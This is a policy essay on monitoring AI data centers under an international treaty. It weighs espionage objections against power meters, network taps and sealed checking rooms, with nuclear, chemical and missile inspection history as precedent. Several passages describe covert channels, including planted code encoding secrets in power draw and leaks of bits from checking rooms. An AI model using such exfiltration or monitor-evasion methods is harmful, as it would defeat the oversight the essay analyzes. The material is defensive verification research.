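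This is the best argument that a coarse reading could help a rival copy something, but the clue would often be unreliable. If the compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of two either way, a 3x saving could look like anything from 1.5x to 6x. Part of the saving might come from distillation, or from post-training at another site. The rival would also have to know which run produced the model, and couldn't make the comparison until the model was released or somebody shared its scores. After a release, outsiders already compare performance with estimated compute, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Treaty readings would make the compute estimate more precise.

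### Finer readings

Frequent power readings would reveal more than averages. If a fault halved a site's power draw for ten minutes, the daily average would fall by about 0.3 percent, which ordinary variation would probably hide, while the hourly average would fall by about 8 percent. With readings every minute, an observer could count the faults and time each recovery. Separate meters on each hall or rack would help show which chips were working together.

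In laboratory studies, researchers have recovered details of a model by measuring a single device's power very frequently at close range. Harack and colleagues consider such theft infeasible with aggregated data. A site's total power draw includes tens of thousands of chips and their cooling equipment, which hides the signal from any one chip.

Readings from individual chips fall between these two cases. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI model used a chip's power, utilization, memory, clock speed and temperature to tell whether the chip was training or running a model, and to classify that model's size. Detailed telemetry can therefore reveal size, but the demonstration doesn't establish how well the method would work on a large cluster. Memory use is also a much more direct clue to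 size than power is, and a site meter doesn't measure it.

For military sites, the exact time of a sensor reading may be more sensitive than its value. Harack and colleagues note that a sensor with precise timestamps could help locate a hidden facility, because a sudden sound or electromagnetic pulse reaches different places at slightly different times. Their proposed remedies include shielding and less precise sensors. A declared commercial data center doesn't face this problem, because its location is already known.

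A treaty could also keep the fine-grained readings inside the building. Harack and colleagues suggest treating power data as confidential and analyzing it under the same protections as models and training data. The inspecting party would then learn whether the readings matched the declared work without seeing the power curve.

### Devices that could capture content

A network tap has to read the contents of traffic, whereas a traffic-volume meter only counts bytes. Cankaya and colleagues would place a gateway device just inside the point where a data center decrypts incoming traffic, so users' questions, the model's answers and any files entering or leaving would often pass through it in readable form.

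The device would turn each batch of traffic into a fingerprint, called a hash, and send only the fingerprints to the inspecting party. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, so the host couldn't alter its records later without being caught. Nobody can work backwards from a fingerprint to the data. An outsider could identify a short, predictable message by fingerprinting every likely version and looking for a match, but large batches or a secret random number mixed into the data prevent this. The fingerprints might still reveal how busy the site is, because more traffic would produce more of them.

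The gateway is meant to make it very hard for a cheating host to get the results of a secret training run out of the building unnoticed, though it wouldn't prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

A host would have good reason to fear hidden functions in taps and power sensors, which Baker and colleagues warn could be used for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, that hosts scan the devices and take apart a random sample, and that the devices stay disconnected from the internet where possible. They expect these precautions to be difficult.

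Cankaya's later design for a whole verification system relies more on controlling the device's output than on trusting the device. The fingerprints would leave through an optical fiber, and a simple glass splitter would give the host an identical copy of the signal. The host would calculate the same fingerprints from its own records and confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. The host's equipment would also convert the light signal to an electrical one and send it on at randomized times, which should destroy any message hidden in the light or its timing. A spy would then need another way to get data out, such as a radio signal or a compromised guard.

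These safeguards are plausible, but nobody has tested the complete system. Cankaya calls the design a working draft and asks readers to find mistakes in it. He leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them.

A site power meter needs far fewer precautions because it can stand outside the building, where the electricity supply enters, with no connection to the computer network. An inspecting party that tampered with the meter might get more detailed power readings than the treaty allowed, and might try to plant other sensors in the same housing. But the meter would be far from the chips and could not access the host's files.

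### Checking samples without disclosing them

Fingerprints are useful only if someone can compare them with the original data. In Cankaya's design, the inspecting party would pick fingerprints at random, and the host would put the matching data into a sealed checking room inside its own data center. The room might contain as few as three racks of computers. The host, the inspecting party and a third party would each supply a set of machines that it trusted. All three sets would rerun the work, and nothing would leave the room unless their verdicts matched. If everything was in order, the inspecting party would learn only which fingerprints had passed.

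Random sampling means that only some of the host's records need to enter the room. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the computers check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A set of 3,000 random checks has a 95 percent chance of detecting false records even if only one in a thousand is false. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the site. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also relies on random challenges, and proposes testing how well a permitted calculation predicts each output, because an output that the calculation predicts exactly can't contain hidden information.

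The checking room would be a tempting target because, to rerun a calculation exactly, its computers need the model's weights, the software versions and details of how the host divided the work among its chips. Cankaya argues that leaking even a few bits from the room could matter.

A leak of 1,000 bits a second would be of little use for stealing weights, because a trillion parameters of 8 bits each would take about 250 years to send. A 500-character description of a technique would take only four seconds, so the host should worry mainly about short insights leaking out among the verdicts.

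An inspecting party might try to extract a secret through the tests. It may want to hide its tests from the host so that the host can't prepare for them, and a hidden test could check whether a model uses a particular technique instead of whether it complies with the treaty. Ten yes-or-no answers would be enough, in principle, to identify one item in a list of a thousand. Baker and colleagues suggest that hosts limit each test to a very small output, such as pass or fail, and let tests run a model but not read individual weights. Hosts would also need to limit the number of tests. Cankaya adds that a device could leak one bit through a deliberate failure, so the parties should agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate.

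Proposals also differ on where to do the checking. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build and secure a neutral data center, to which hosts would send encrypted data. Cankaya prefers to keep even encrypted data at the host's site. Many hosts would probably find that easier to accept, though every additional checking room needs its own guards and could leak. A shared center would be easier to guard intensively, but one break-in could expose several countries' secrets.

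Cankaya's long-term alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way for the host to prove a statement about its data without showing the data to anyone. The inspecting party's machines would no longer need to handle the host's secrets. The calculations are still slow. Researchers needed 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. For now, standard versions also require the host to disclose the model's architecture, a secret that a power meter can't reveal.

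### Rules that need more than a power meter

Cankaya doubts that knowing total training compute, or the split between training and running models, would be enough to catch covert AI development. His examples of possible treaty rules include allowing only approved models and banning certain uses, such as fraud. A model draws much the same power whether it is helping with fraud or with homework. To enforce such rules, an inspecting party would need evidence of what the chips had processed, which would require taps and checking rooms or some equally intrusive substitute.

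A treaty that only capped training compute could rely more on chip counts and power readings, but it might have to cover many sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that developers may learn to spread one run across data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site would draw only 7 megawatts. Under the same assumptions as before, eight of them could perform about 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Inspectors would have to add up readings from every site of that size, which would let them estimate the host's entire AI computing capacity and how it changed from month to month. That estimate could be more useful to a rival government than the readings from any single site.

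## How espionage objections fared in earlier inspection regimes

Governments have accused foreign inspectors of spying since the first talks on limiting nuclear tests. Declassified papers and later events now make it possible to judge several of those accusations fairly. Some were accurate, while others gave governments a respectable excuse to refuse agreements they disliked for other reasons.

### The test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

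In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does. The Americans therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the talks became a dispute over the number of visits. In the early 1960s the standard American figure was 20 a year, enough to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union would usually accept no more than three.

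If 20 visits covered a fifth of the tremors, there were about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If a cheating state hid five explosions among them and inspectors picked sites at random, three visits would have a 14 percent chance of reaching at least one explosion, seven visits a 31 percent chance, and 20 visits a 68 percent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven visits. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that neither seven nor three came from a technical expert, because each side was making a political judgment about how much doubt to accept.

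The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said inspectors would be spies, and he had grounds for suspicion. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane over its territory. When the American ambassador tried two years later to interest him in an inspection plan meant to accommodate Soviet secrecy, Khrushchev kept bringing up the U-2, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their meeting. Burr and Montford add that American officials saw inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to what President Eisenhower called "qualified observers".

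Khrushchev gave a further reason in his memoirs. He wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Hiding that weakness was useful in the late 1950s, when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, but much less so by 1963. American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, and in October 1961 the US deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States had the stronger nuclear force. A few visits to the sites of tremors would have revealed little more.

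In a September letter, Khrushchev (1962) offered another way to settle doubtful cases. He took up a proposal for unstaffed automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil, soon known as black boxes. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, objected that the three proposed sites lay outside the regions with the most earthquakes, where the stations would be most useful for telling earthquakes from explosions. He also wanted outside observers to check the stations periodically. To ease Khrushchev's fears, he offered to accept any reasonable security rules for inspectors traveling to a site and said he did not want to use the visits to gather other information. Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations and repeated his offer of two or three visits.

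The numbers then came fairly close. Khrushchev thought an American negotiator had offered two to four visits, though the negotiator said he had mentioned eight to ten. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five. In April 1963 the Western ambassadors reportedly proposed 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year (Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*).

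By July Khrushchev had withdrawn his offer. Harriman, the American envoy, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev refused even one inspection but still accepted black boxes. When Harriman assured him that the United States had no espionage in mind, Khrushchev said this reminded him of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, and Khrushchev replied that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

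At the same meeting, Khrushchev offered to accept Western inspectors at Soviet railway junctions, ports, airfields and main roads, to guard against surprise attacks, if Soviet inspectors could be stationed at similar sites in the West. He could evidently tolerate foreign inspectors at fixed posts on equal terms. He was apparently more worried about teams that chose where to go after each tremor, or he had lost interest in a comprehensive ban.

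On August 5 the three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from outside one another's territory. Underground tests continued for decades, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made them routine. Negotiators completed a comprehensive ban in 1996. Its monitoring system includes seismic stations on members' soil that send data to a shared center in Vienna, much as the black boxes would have. The system detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, although the treaty has never entered into force. Daley points out that scientists spent two decades developing and testing the ideas behind the system, so the black boxes Khrushchev offered in 1963 could not yet have fully monitored a comprehensive ban.

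### Eavesdropping inside the UN teams in Iraq

Iraq had much less freedom to refuse inspections than the Soviet Union, because the UN Security Council imposed them as a condition of the ceasefire after the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to find and destroy Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraqi officials often blocked its teams and accused them of spying for the United States.

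Part of the accusation was true. Lippman and Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial radio equipment that captured the coded communications of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings. The eavesdropping was connected with UNSCOM's task, because UNSCOM was trying to learn how Iraq hid weapons. Scott Ritter, who led that effort, said his team threw away anything about Hussein's personal safety. In an article reposted by Global Policy Forum, he added that the United States took over the eavesdropping in March 1998.

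Another operation had no such justification. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to its headquarters in Baghdad. According to unnamed American officials, the technicians also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Gellman (1999) wrote that UNSCOM neither authorized the operation nor benefited from it. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the White House and State Department would not comment directly, while the UN secretary-general and both men who had led UNSCOM denied any knowledge of it. Two months earlier, the administration had described the intelligence it received as a by-product of the inspectors' mission, according to Lippman and Goshko (1999) in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*.

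Iraq's leaders had good reason to fear this. The CIA had backed a failed coup against Hussein in 1996, and the intercepted messages exposed the people who guarded him. William Arkin, a military analyst hired by the secretary-general's office to look into the allegations, wrote that the eavesdropping mapped Hussein's inner circle well enough to help the United States choose bombing targets (quoted on the blog Emptywheel). American and British aircraft bombed Iraq in December 1998, just after the inspectors left.

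Iraqi officials may have obstructed the inspectors in the late 1990s mainly to protect Hussein's security apparatus. This interpretation draws partly on Iraqi records captured in 2003, and it fits the discovery after the American-led invasion that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons. But Iraq had lied about its biological weapons program until 1995, so outsiders could not easily tell whether a blocked inspection protected weapons or Hussein.

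The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries, so an advisory panel urged the new body to rely on UN employees where it could. The panel also advised that relations with intelligence providers be "one-way only", according to Disarmament Diplomacy, so that governments could pass information to inspectors but get none back. The Mail & Guardian reported that UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, assembled a team of 270 people from 44 countries, of whom only 27 were American.

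The Institute for Science and International Security thought the one-way rule went too far. Inspectors who found a suspicious machine had routinely asked the supplier country for more information, and the institute argued that ending these exchanges would weaken inspections. It sensibly distinguished sharing evidence about banned weapons from running unrelated spying missions, but a host can't easily check which is happening. In 2002 the United States wanted to send its own experts and equipment with UNMOVIC's teams. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that France, Russia, Iraq and others called this a pretext for spying under the UN flag.

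Inspectors returned in November 2002 under new rules that dealt with much of Iraq's complaint. They had found no stockpiles when the United States and its allies invaded the following March, before the inspectors had finished.

### Brazil's screened centrifuges

Brazil built a plant at Resende to enrich uranium for its nuclear power stations. The plant uses centrifuges, cylinders that spin very fast to separate uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Longer enrichment can produce material for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspection body, monitors such plants. In 2004 Brazil put panels around its centrifuges and would not let the agency's inspectors see the machines.

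Brazilian officials said their navy had developed an unusually efficient centrifuge with magnetic bearings, and that competitors could copy the design if they saw it. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch company, and they later helped the nuclear programs of Pakistan, Libya, Iran and North Korea. Concealing a centrifuge from inspectors of many nationalities can therefore help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons as well as protect a business. Other countries also guard their designs, but since the 1980s several have let inspectors walk through centrifuge halls at short notice along agreed routes.

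Inspectors could do much of their checking for missing uranium without seeing a centrifuge, by weighing and sampling the material that entered and left the enrichment plant. Producing 1 kilogram of fuel that contains 4 percent uranium-235 takes about 9 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 8 kilograms of waste at 0.3 percent. The natural uranium contains about 64 grams of uranium-235, of which 40 grams end up in the fuel and 24 grams in the waste. If an inspector's measurements don't balance in this way, some uranium may be missing.

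That check would miss uranium the operator never declared. It could also miss hidden pipes that sent enriched uranium back through the centrifuges until it was suitable for a bomb, so the inspectors needed to see the pipes and valves around them. In November 2004 the two sides agreed on an arrangement that left the centrifuges covered but gave inspectors a better view of the pipework. The plant began operating in 2006.

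Brazil's motive remains disputed. In *Science* in October 2004, Liz Palmer and Gary Milhollin, of an American group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, suggested that Brazil might be hiding the foreign origin of its technology. They also calculated that the plant's first planned stage could make enough uranium for five or six warheads a year. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, said at the time that he was not concerned that Brazil wanted nuclear weapons. Other observers thought Brazil was acting out of national pride or seeking leverage, as the United States was pressing countries to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access. Brazil had still not signed it two decades later.

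Panels would hide a copied design as well as an original one, so Brazil's refusal alone couldn't show which explanation was right. The IAEA didn't have to decide, because the evidence that mattered for detecting a bomb program came from the pipes and the uranium measurements, whatever Brazil wanted to hide about the origin or performance of its machines.

### Biological and chemical plants

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain facilities, accept short visits and permit investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft. He argued that it would do little to catch cheaters and would endanger American biodefense and companies'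 confidential information.

The commercial argument had some substance. Many drug companies make their products with microbes or cells they have improved over years, and a visitor who took a few might be able to grow the company's production strain. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose research Daley cites, explain that such plants are hard to inspect because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or weapons, and the building around it may hold valuable processes unrelated to weapons.

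The protocol's supporters answered that the draft let hosts limit what visitors saw during routine visits, and that drug makers already admit government inspectors who check product safety. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because a company can trust its own country's drug regulator more than a visitor from a rival state. But European governments, whose drug companies would have run the same risk, supported the protocol. Companies could also ask for tighter rules, for example on taking samples.

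Some critics suspected that the United States mainly wanted to protect secret biodefense work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported on several such projects, including one in which the CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Mahley had openly named biodefense as a concern, and protections for companies could not address it.

The best American argument was that the visits wouldn't work. A small team on a brief visit might be unable to tell a weapons plant from a vaccine plant, and industry specialists consulted by the Stimson Center, a Washington research organization, were skeptical for similar reasons. If they were right, companies would have run a risk for almost no benefit. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate altogether. The convention still has no standing inspection system, which Daley attributes to disputes over export controls as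 well as biodefense and commercial secrets.

American chemical companies had accepted more intrusive inspections a few years earlier. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, opens many commercial plants to routine inspection and lets any member demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspicious site in another member state. Many drug companies also handle chemicals that the convention covers.

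The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets through managed access, which lets the host shield sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to whether particular banned substances are present. It can also have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of entering all of them. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in some other way.

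Chemical manufacturers helped shape these rules and took part in trial inspections before the treaty was finished. They also had a commercial reason to support the convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Their trade association estimated that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The biological protocol offered drug companies no comparable benefit. Chemical secrets were also easier to protect, since an inspector can test for a nerve agent without learning how a factory makes its other products, and a chemical sample, unlike a live microbe, can't be grown into more.

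The United States still added its own protections in its 1998 law on the convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Other countries could claim the same exceptions. Inspectors had made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants by 2025, but no member had ever requested a challenge inspection, so managed access had never been tried in the most difficult kind of inspection.

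### Missile telemetry

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union learned about each other's missiles by intercepting test data. A missile under test radios measurements such as acceleration, fuel use and the timing of each stage to engineers on the ground, and anyone with a suitable receiver can record the signal.

These measurements can reveal how much a missile carries. If the same engine keeps pushing with the same force after the missile releases a warhead, the lighter vehicle accelerates faster. With acceleration *a₁* before the release and *a₂* after it,

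warhead's share of the total mass = 1 − *a₁* / *a₂*

If the acceleration rises by 5 percent after a warhead is released, the warhead made up about 4.8 percent of the mass. An analyst can also count the releases and estimate the missile's throw-weight, the total weight it can send toward its targets.

In the 1970s, the Soviet Union began encrypting some of the data its missiles transmitted during flight tests. The SALT II treaty of 1979 prohibited encryption that obstructed verification, but the United States never ratified it, and the two sides disagreed about what the rule covered. When Soviet officials asked which measurements the Americans needed, the Americans declined to answer because the list would have shown how much they could intercept and understand.

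The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, replaced this with a much clearer rule. Each side had to broadcast all measurements from its long-range missile tests, with limited exceptions. It could not encrypt or jam the signal, and after each flight it had to give the other side recordings and the data needed to interpret them. Because START capped throw-weight and the number of warheads on each type of missile, the measurements helped check compliance directly. They revealed a missile's performance to the state it was aimed at, but not how to manufacture its engines or guidance system.

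The host took the measurements with its own instruments, so the other side did not need to install equipment that might contain a hidden antenna. The other side could also record the broadcast itself and compare it with the recordings it was given, so a host that altered them would risk exposure.

The telemetry exchange shrank under New START, which took effect in 2011. The new treaty had no throw-weight limit and let inspectors count the warheads on selected missiles, so the Obama administration said it didn't need telemetry to verify the treaty's limits. Russia had also come to see the exchange as one-sided because it was testing new missiles while the United States was mostly testing old ones. In December 2009 the Russian prime minister, Vladimir Putin, suggested that the Americans share data on their missile defenses in return. The two sides agreed to exchange telemetry from the same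 number of flights, up to five a year each, and the testing side chose the flights. Each side could encrypt data from its other tests.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired in February 2026. Neither side had to prove that the data had harmed it. The telemetry exchange had lost much of its purpose when the throw-weight limit disappeared, and it ended because of a wider political conflict.

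### What separated refusals from agreements

The table compares who controlled the instruments and what the host offered in place of full access.

| Case | Who controlled the instruments or access | Alternative the host offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban talks | Disputed | Automatic seismic stations | Underground tests left out |
| UNSCOM in Iraq | Inspectors and the governments that supplied them | None that inspectors trusted | Inspections collapsed |
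| Resende | IAEA measured uranium; Brazil controlled the view | Visible pipework, covered centrifuges | Agreement |
| Biological protocol | Host could limit routine visits | No substitute for visits | United States rejected the draft |
| Chemical convention | Inspectors, within managed access | A duty to resolve concerns by other means | Agreement |
| START | The testing state, with the other side listening | None needed | Agreement, later reduced |

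The value of the secret only partly explains whether these disputes were settled. The disputes over missile telemetry and Brazil's centrifuge design both ended in agreements, even though an enemy could learn from telemetry what a nuclear weapon could do, and the centrifuge design could have stayed useful for decades. Khrushchev still refused inspectors, although the weakness he wanted to hide was largely public by 1963.

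The more important factor was whether inspectors could answer their question without learning the secret. At Resende, they could trace the uranium without learning the centrifuge's design. In Iraq, the forces that guarded Hussein were also suspected of hiding weapons, so inspectors who investigated the weapons also learned about his security. Biological plants posed a milder version of this problem, because a sample that proved what a plant was making might also contain its most valuable strain.

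The clearest difference between START and the Iraq inspections was who controlled the instruments. Missile telemetry was sensitive, but each side knew exactly what it was handing over. Iraq didn't know what was inside UNSCOM's camera equipment, and neither did the UN. Host control is not enough by itself, since a host could tamper with its own instruments. START therefore let each side record the other's telemetry broadcasts independently, and IAEA inspectors weighed and sampled Brazil's uranium themselves.

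Whether a state proposes an alternative also helps show whether it objects to a particular inspection method or to verification itself. Brazil's alternative satisfied the IAEA. Khrushchev's was serious but limited by the seismology of his time. The United States left the biological weapons talks without proposing another way to check what factories were making. Later in 2001 it suggested steps such as national criminal laws and better procedures for investigating suspicious outbreaks, which might detect an attack but would seldom reveal a secret factory.

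Politics affected all these outcomes too. Relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good in 1991, Brazil was on friendly terms with most of the countries that doubted it, and Iraq had just lost a war. Reciprocity probably helped START and the chemical convention, since each government could inspect others in return for being inspected. Six cases are too few to show how much each factor mattered.

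Daley compares this history with the monitoring of AI data centers and proposes that a host should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed through the agreed channels. UNSCOM's cameras would have failed that test. He says it is conjecture whether any system for monitoring AI training could pass it against a hostile state.

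## Whether fear of telemetry leakage justifies refusing monitoring

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI. Neither appears to have publicly asked the other to accept a power meter. If one did, the other could object that the readings would reveal secrets. The strength of that objection would depend on what the meter records, who receives the readings and what work the site does.

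### The case for refusing

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) explains that states fear rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and that companies fear losing the insights behind their lead. A host could cite both fears and add that it can't be sure what a foreign device records. American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment, which is a fair precedent for that doubt.

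Even a meter that records only power could be used to leak a secret. Malicious code already running inside the data center could encode a message in the readings by making the chips work harder in some hours than in others. At one bit per hourly reading, sending a 500-character description of a training technique would take about five and a half months. This attack matters most at the best-protected sites, because code that could reach the internet could send the secret directly.

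Small leaks also add up. Suppose a rival's estimate of a developer's training compute is typically wrong by a factor of 3. Averaging *n* such independent estimates on a logarithmic scale cuts the typical error to a factor of 3^(1/√*n*), which is 1.7 for four estimates and 1.4 for ten. One meter reading accurate to within a factor of 1.4 would therefore be worth about ten estimates. The rival could then compare this figure with test scores, job advertisements and reports from its spies.

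The host may fear leaks even if it believes its companies have few secrets. Their lead might depend on two or three ideas short enough to explain in a phone call, and a security service that can't predict which leak will expose those ideas may prefer to close every leak it can.

Capacity and schedules can also be legitimate state secrets, even though they wouldn't help anyone build a model. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire says the United States has the advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Readings showing a wider gap than Beijing expected might persuade it to stop racing, or to take some drastic step before the gap grew. Washington couldn't predict which, so it has a decent reason to keep its figures secret.

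### How well the reply works

Site-level power readings are of little use for copying a developer's work, since averaging more of them only improves the estimate of total compute. The planted-code attack is an exception, but a treaty could nearly rule it out by reducing the number of readings. At one bit a day, sending the 500-character message would take eleven years.

Sensors could still speed up the loss of secrets, despite the common reply that the best ones already leak faster through staff moves, papers and copied outputs. If an idea would reach a rival in twelve months through hiring but in one month through a sensor, the sensor would shorten the host's lead by eleven months. Hiring also seems to spread ideas mainly among American companies, while a treaty sensor would send its data straight to a foreign government or a body that includes one. The reply works for a site meter only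 because such a meter can't pick up ideas.

Changing who receives the readings, and when, would also protect schedules, but with some drawbacks for the treaty. On the earlier assumptions of 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 35 percent utilization, a 100-megawatt site could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 46 days. If the rival state received the readings three months late, they would be of little use for timing a product launch, but a banned run would have finished six weeks before the rival saw data from its first day. A better arrangement might send prompt readings to a neutral body and give the rival state only that body's verdicts at first, with the readings to follow later. The host would then have to trust the body's staff, and Iraq had good reason not to trust its inspectors.

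With these limits in place, the rival would mostly learn the rough capacity of a site whose substations and cooling units it could already photograph from space. Fear of leaking trade secrets doesn't justify refusing a coarse meter at a declared civilian data center, because refusal would deprive other states of a basic check on compliance while giving the host's companies almost no protection.

### Devices inside the network and military sites

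The reply is much weaker for network taps and checking rooms, which handle the secrets themselves. Defenders of the taps and rooms rely partly on confidential computing, in which hardware runs a calculation on private data and reveals only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have shown that several organizations can inspect code together and then run it on data they don't want to show one another. Harack thinks this technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but writes that it might be foolhardy to bet state secrets on it against the United States or China, because its makers didn't design it to withstand a great power.

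Harack's more secure version depends on a neutral data center, which nobody has built. In their larger study, Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable if governments adopted them today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around both chip-based checks and external devices until research makes substantial progress.

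A host that accepted a tap in 2027 would therefore risk a leak without getting reliable evidence about the other side. American negotiators objected to the biological weapons protocol in 2001 on similar grounds, and the objection is currently sound for taps. It would no longer be sound if the devices passed thorough testing by the parties, so a state that relies on it should be willing to help with the testing.

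At military sites, even a plain power meter could reveal sensitive information. If intelligence analysts ran their AI systems at a metered site, a sudden surge in power use might warn an enemy of a coming operation. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI and that future treaties might have to govern even those uses. They call the resulting conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements. They recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

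A treaty could exempt military computing up to a limit, but the limit would have to be low. On the same assumptions as before, 50 megawatts of exempt computing could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months, while 10 megawatts would take about 15 months. Inspectors would have to check the limit from outside, using satellite images and the size of the power connection. An army that came to depend on AI would also soon want more than 10 megawatts. No proposal removes this problem. It is reasonable for a host to refuse continuous readings at a military site, and also for other states to refuse a treaty that exempts a lot of military computing.

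### Why a company might admit an evaluator but refuse a meter

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which AI developers agreed to work with independent auditors, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (2026).

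Anthropic acted first, in October, when it gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

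OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Staff from these organizations may see model checkpoints, source code and training data if an evaluation requires it. Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to attest. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't give the employee-level access Altman promised. He seems right, since an employee's access doesn't usually depend on one assessment.

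These evaluators can see far more than a power meter could record, yet a company might sensibly admit them and refuse the meter.

| | Embedded evaluator | Rival state's site meter |
|---|---|---|
| What it can observe | Internal systems, and in some cases code, training data and unreleased models | Total power |
| Who chooses it | The company | The treaty's members |
| What leaves the building | Published conclusions, with some redactions | Every reading, unless the treaty limits them |
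| What the recipient could do with a secret | Little, unless its staff leak it or join a competitor | Plan against the host or brief its own companies |
| The host's remedy for abuse | End the agreement or go to court | Protest or leave the treaty |

The company also benefits from an evaluator, because a favorable report may reassure customers and regulators. It might gain nothing directly from a meter, though it would gain if the treaty also restrained its foreign competitors.

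A company that refused monitoring on these grounds would be objecting more to who receives the information than to sharing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, and gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive information. Its answer is to let evaluators examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. A treaty body could do the same with power readings. It could also have the right to challenge redactions, as METR does, so that a host could withhold an item but couldn't hide having done so.

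NDTV notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. No rival government would accept an inspector picked by the host, so the parties to a treaty would have to agree on the inspectors or rely on jointly inspected code. Harack prefers code for sensitive data because a program, unlike a person, need not retain what it processes.

According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings would leak trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks and settled for narrow redactions. If a company or state objects only to protect a secret, it can usually compromise once someone offers a way to protect that secret.

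### What a refusal might hide

A state could have several other reasons to keep sensors out, and it could cite trade secrets whichever one applied. It might want to hide its total capacity. American companies announce many of their sites, so Washington would probably learn more from meters in China than Beijing would from meters in the United States. If a Chinese site drew little power, American officials might conclude that export controls on chips were working and tighten them. If it drew a lot, they might ask where the chips came from.

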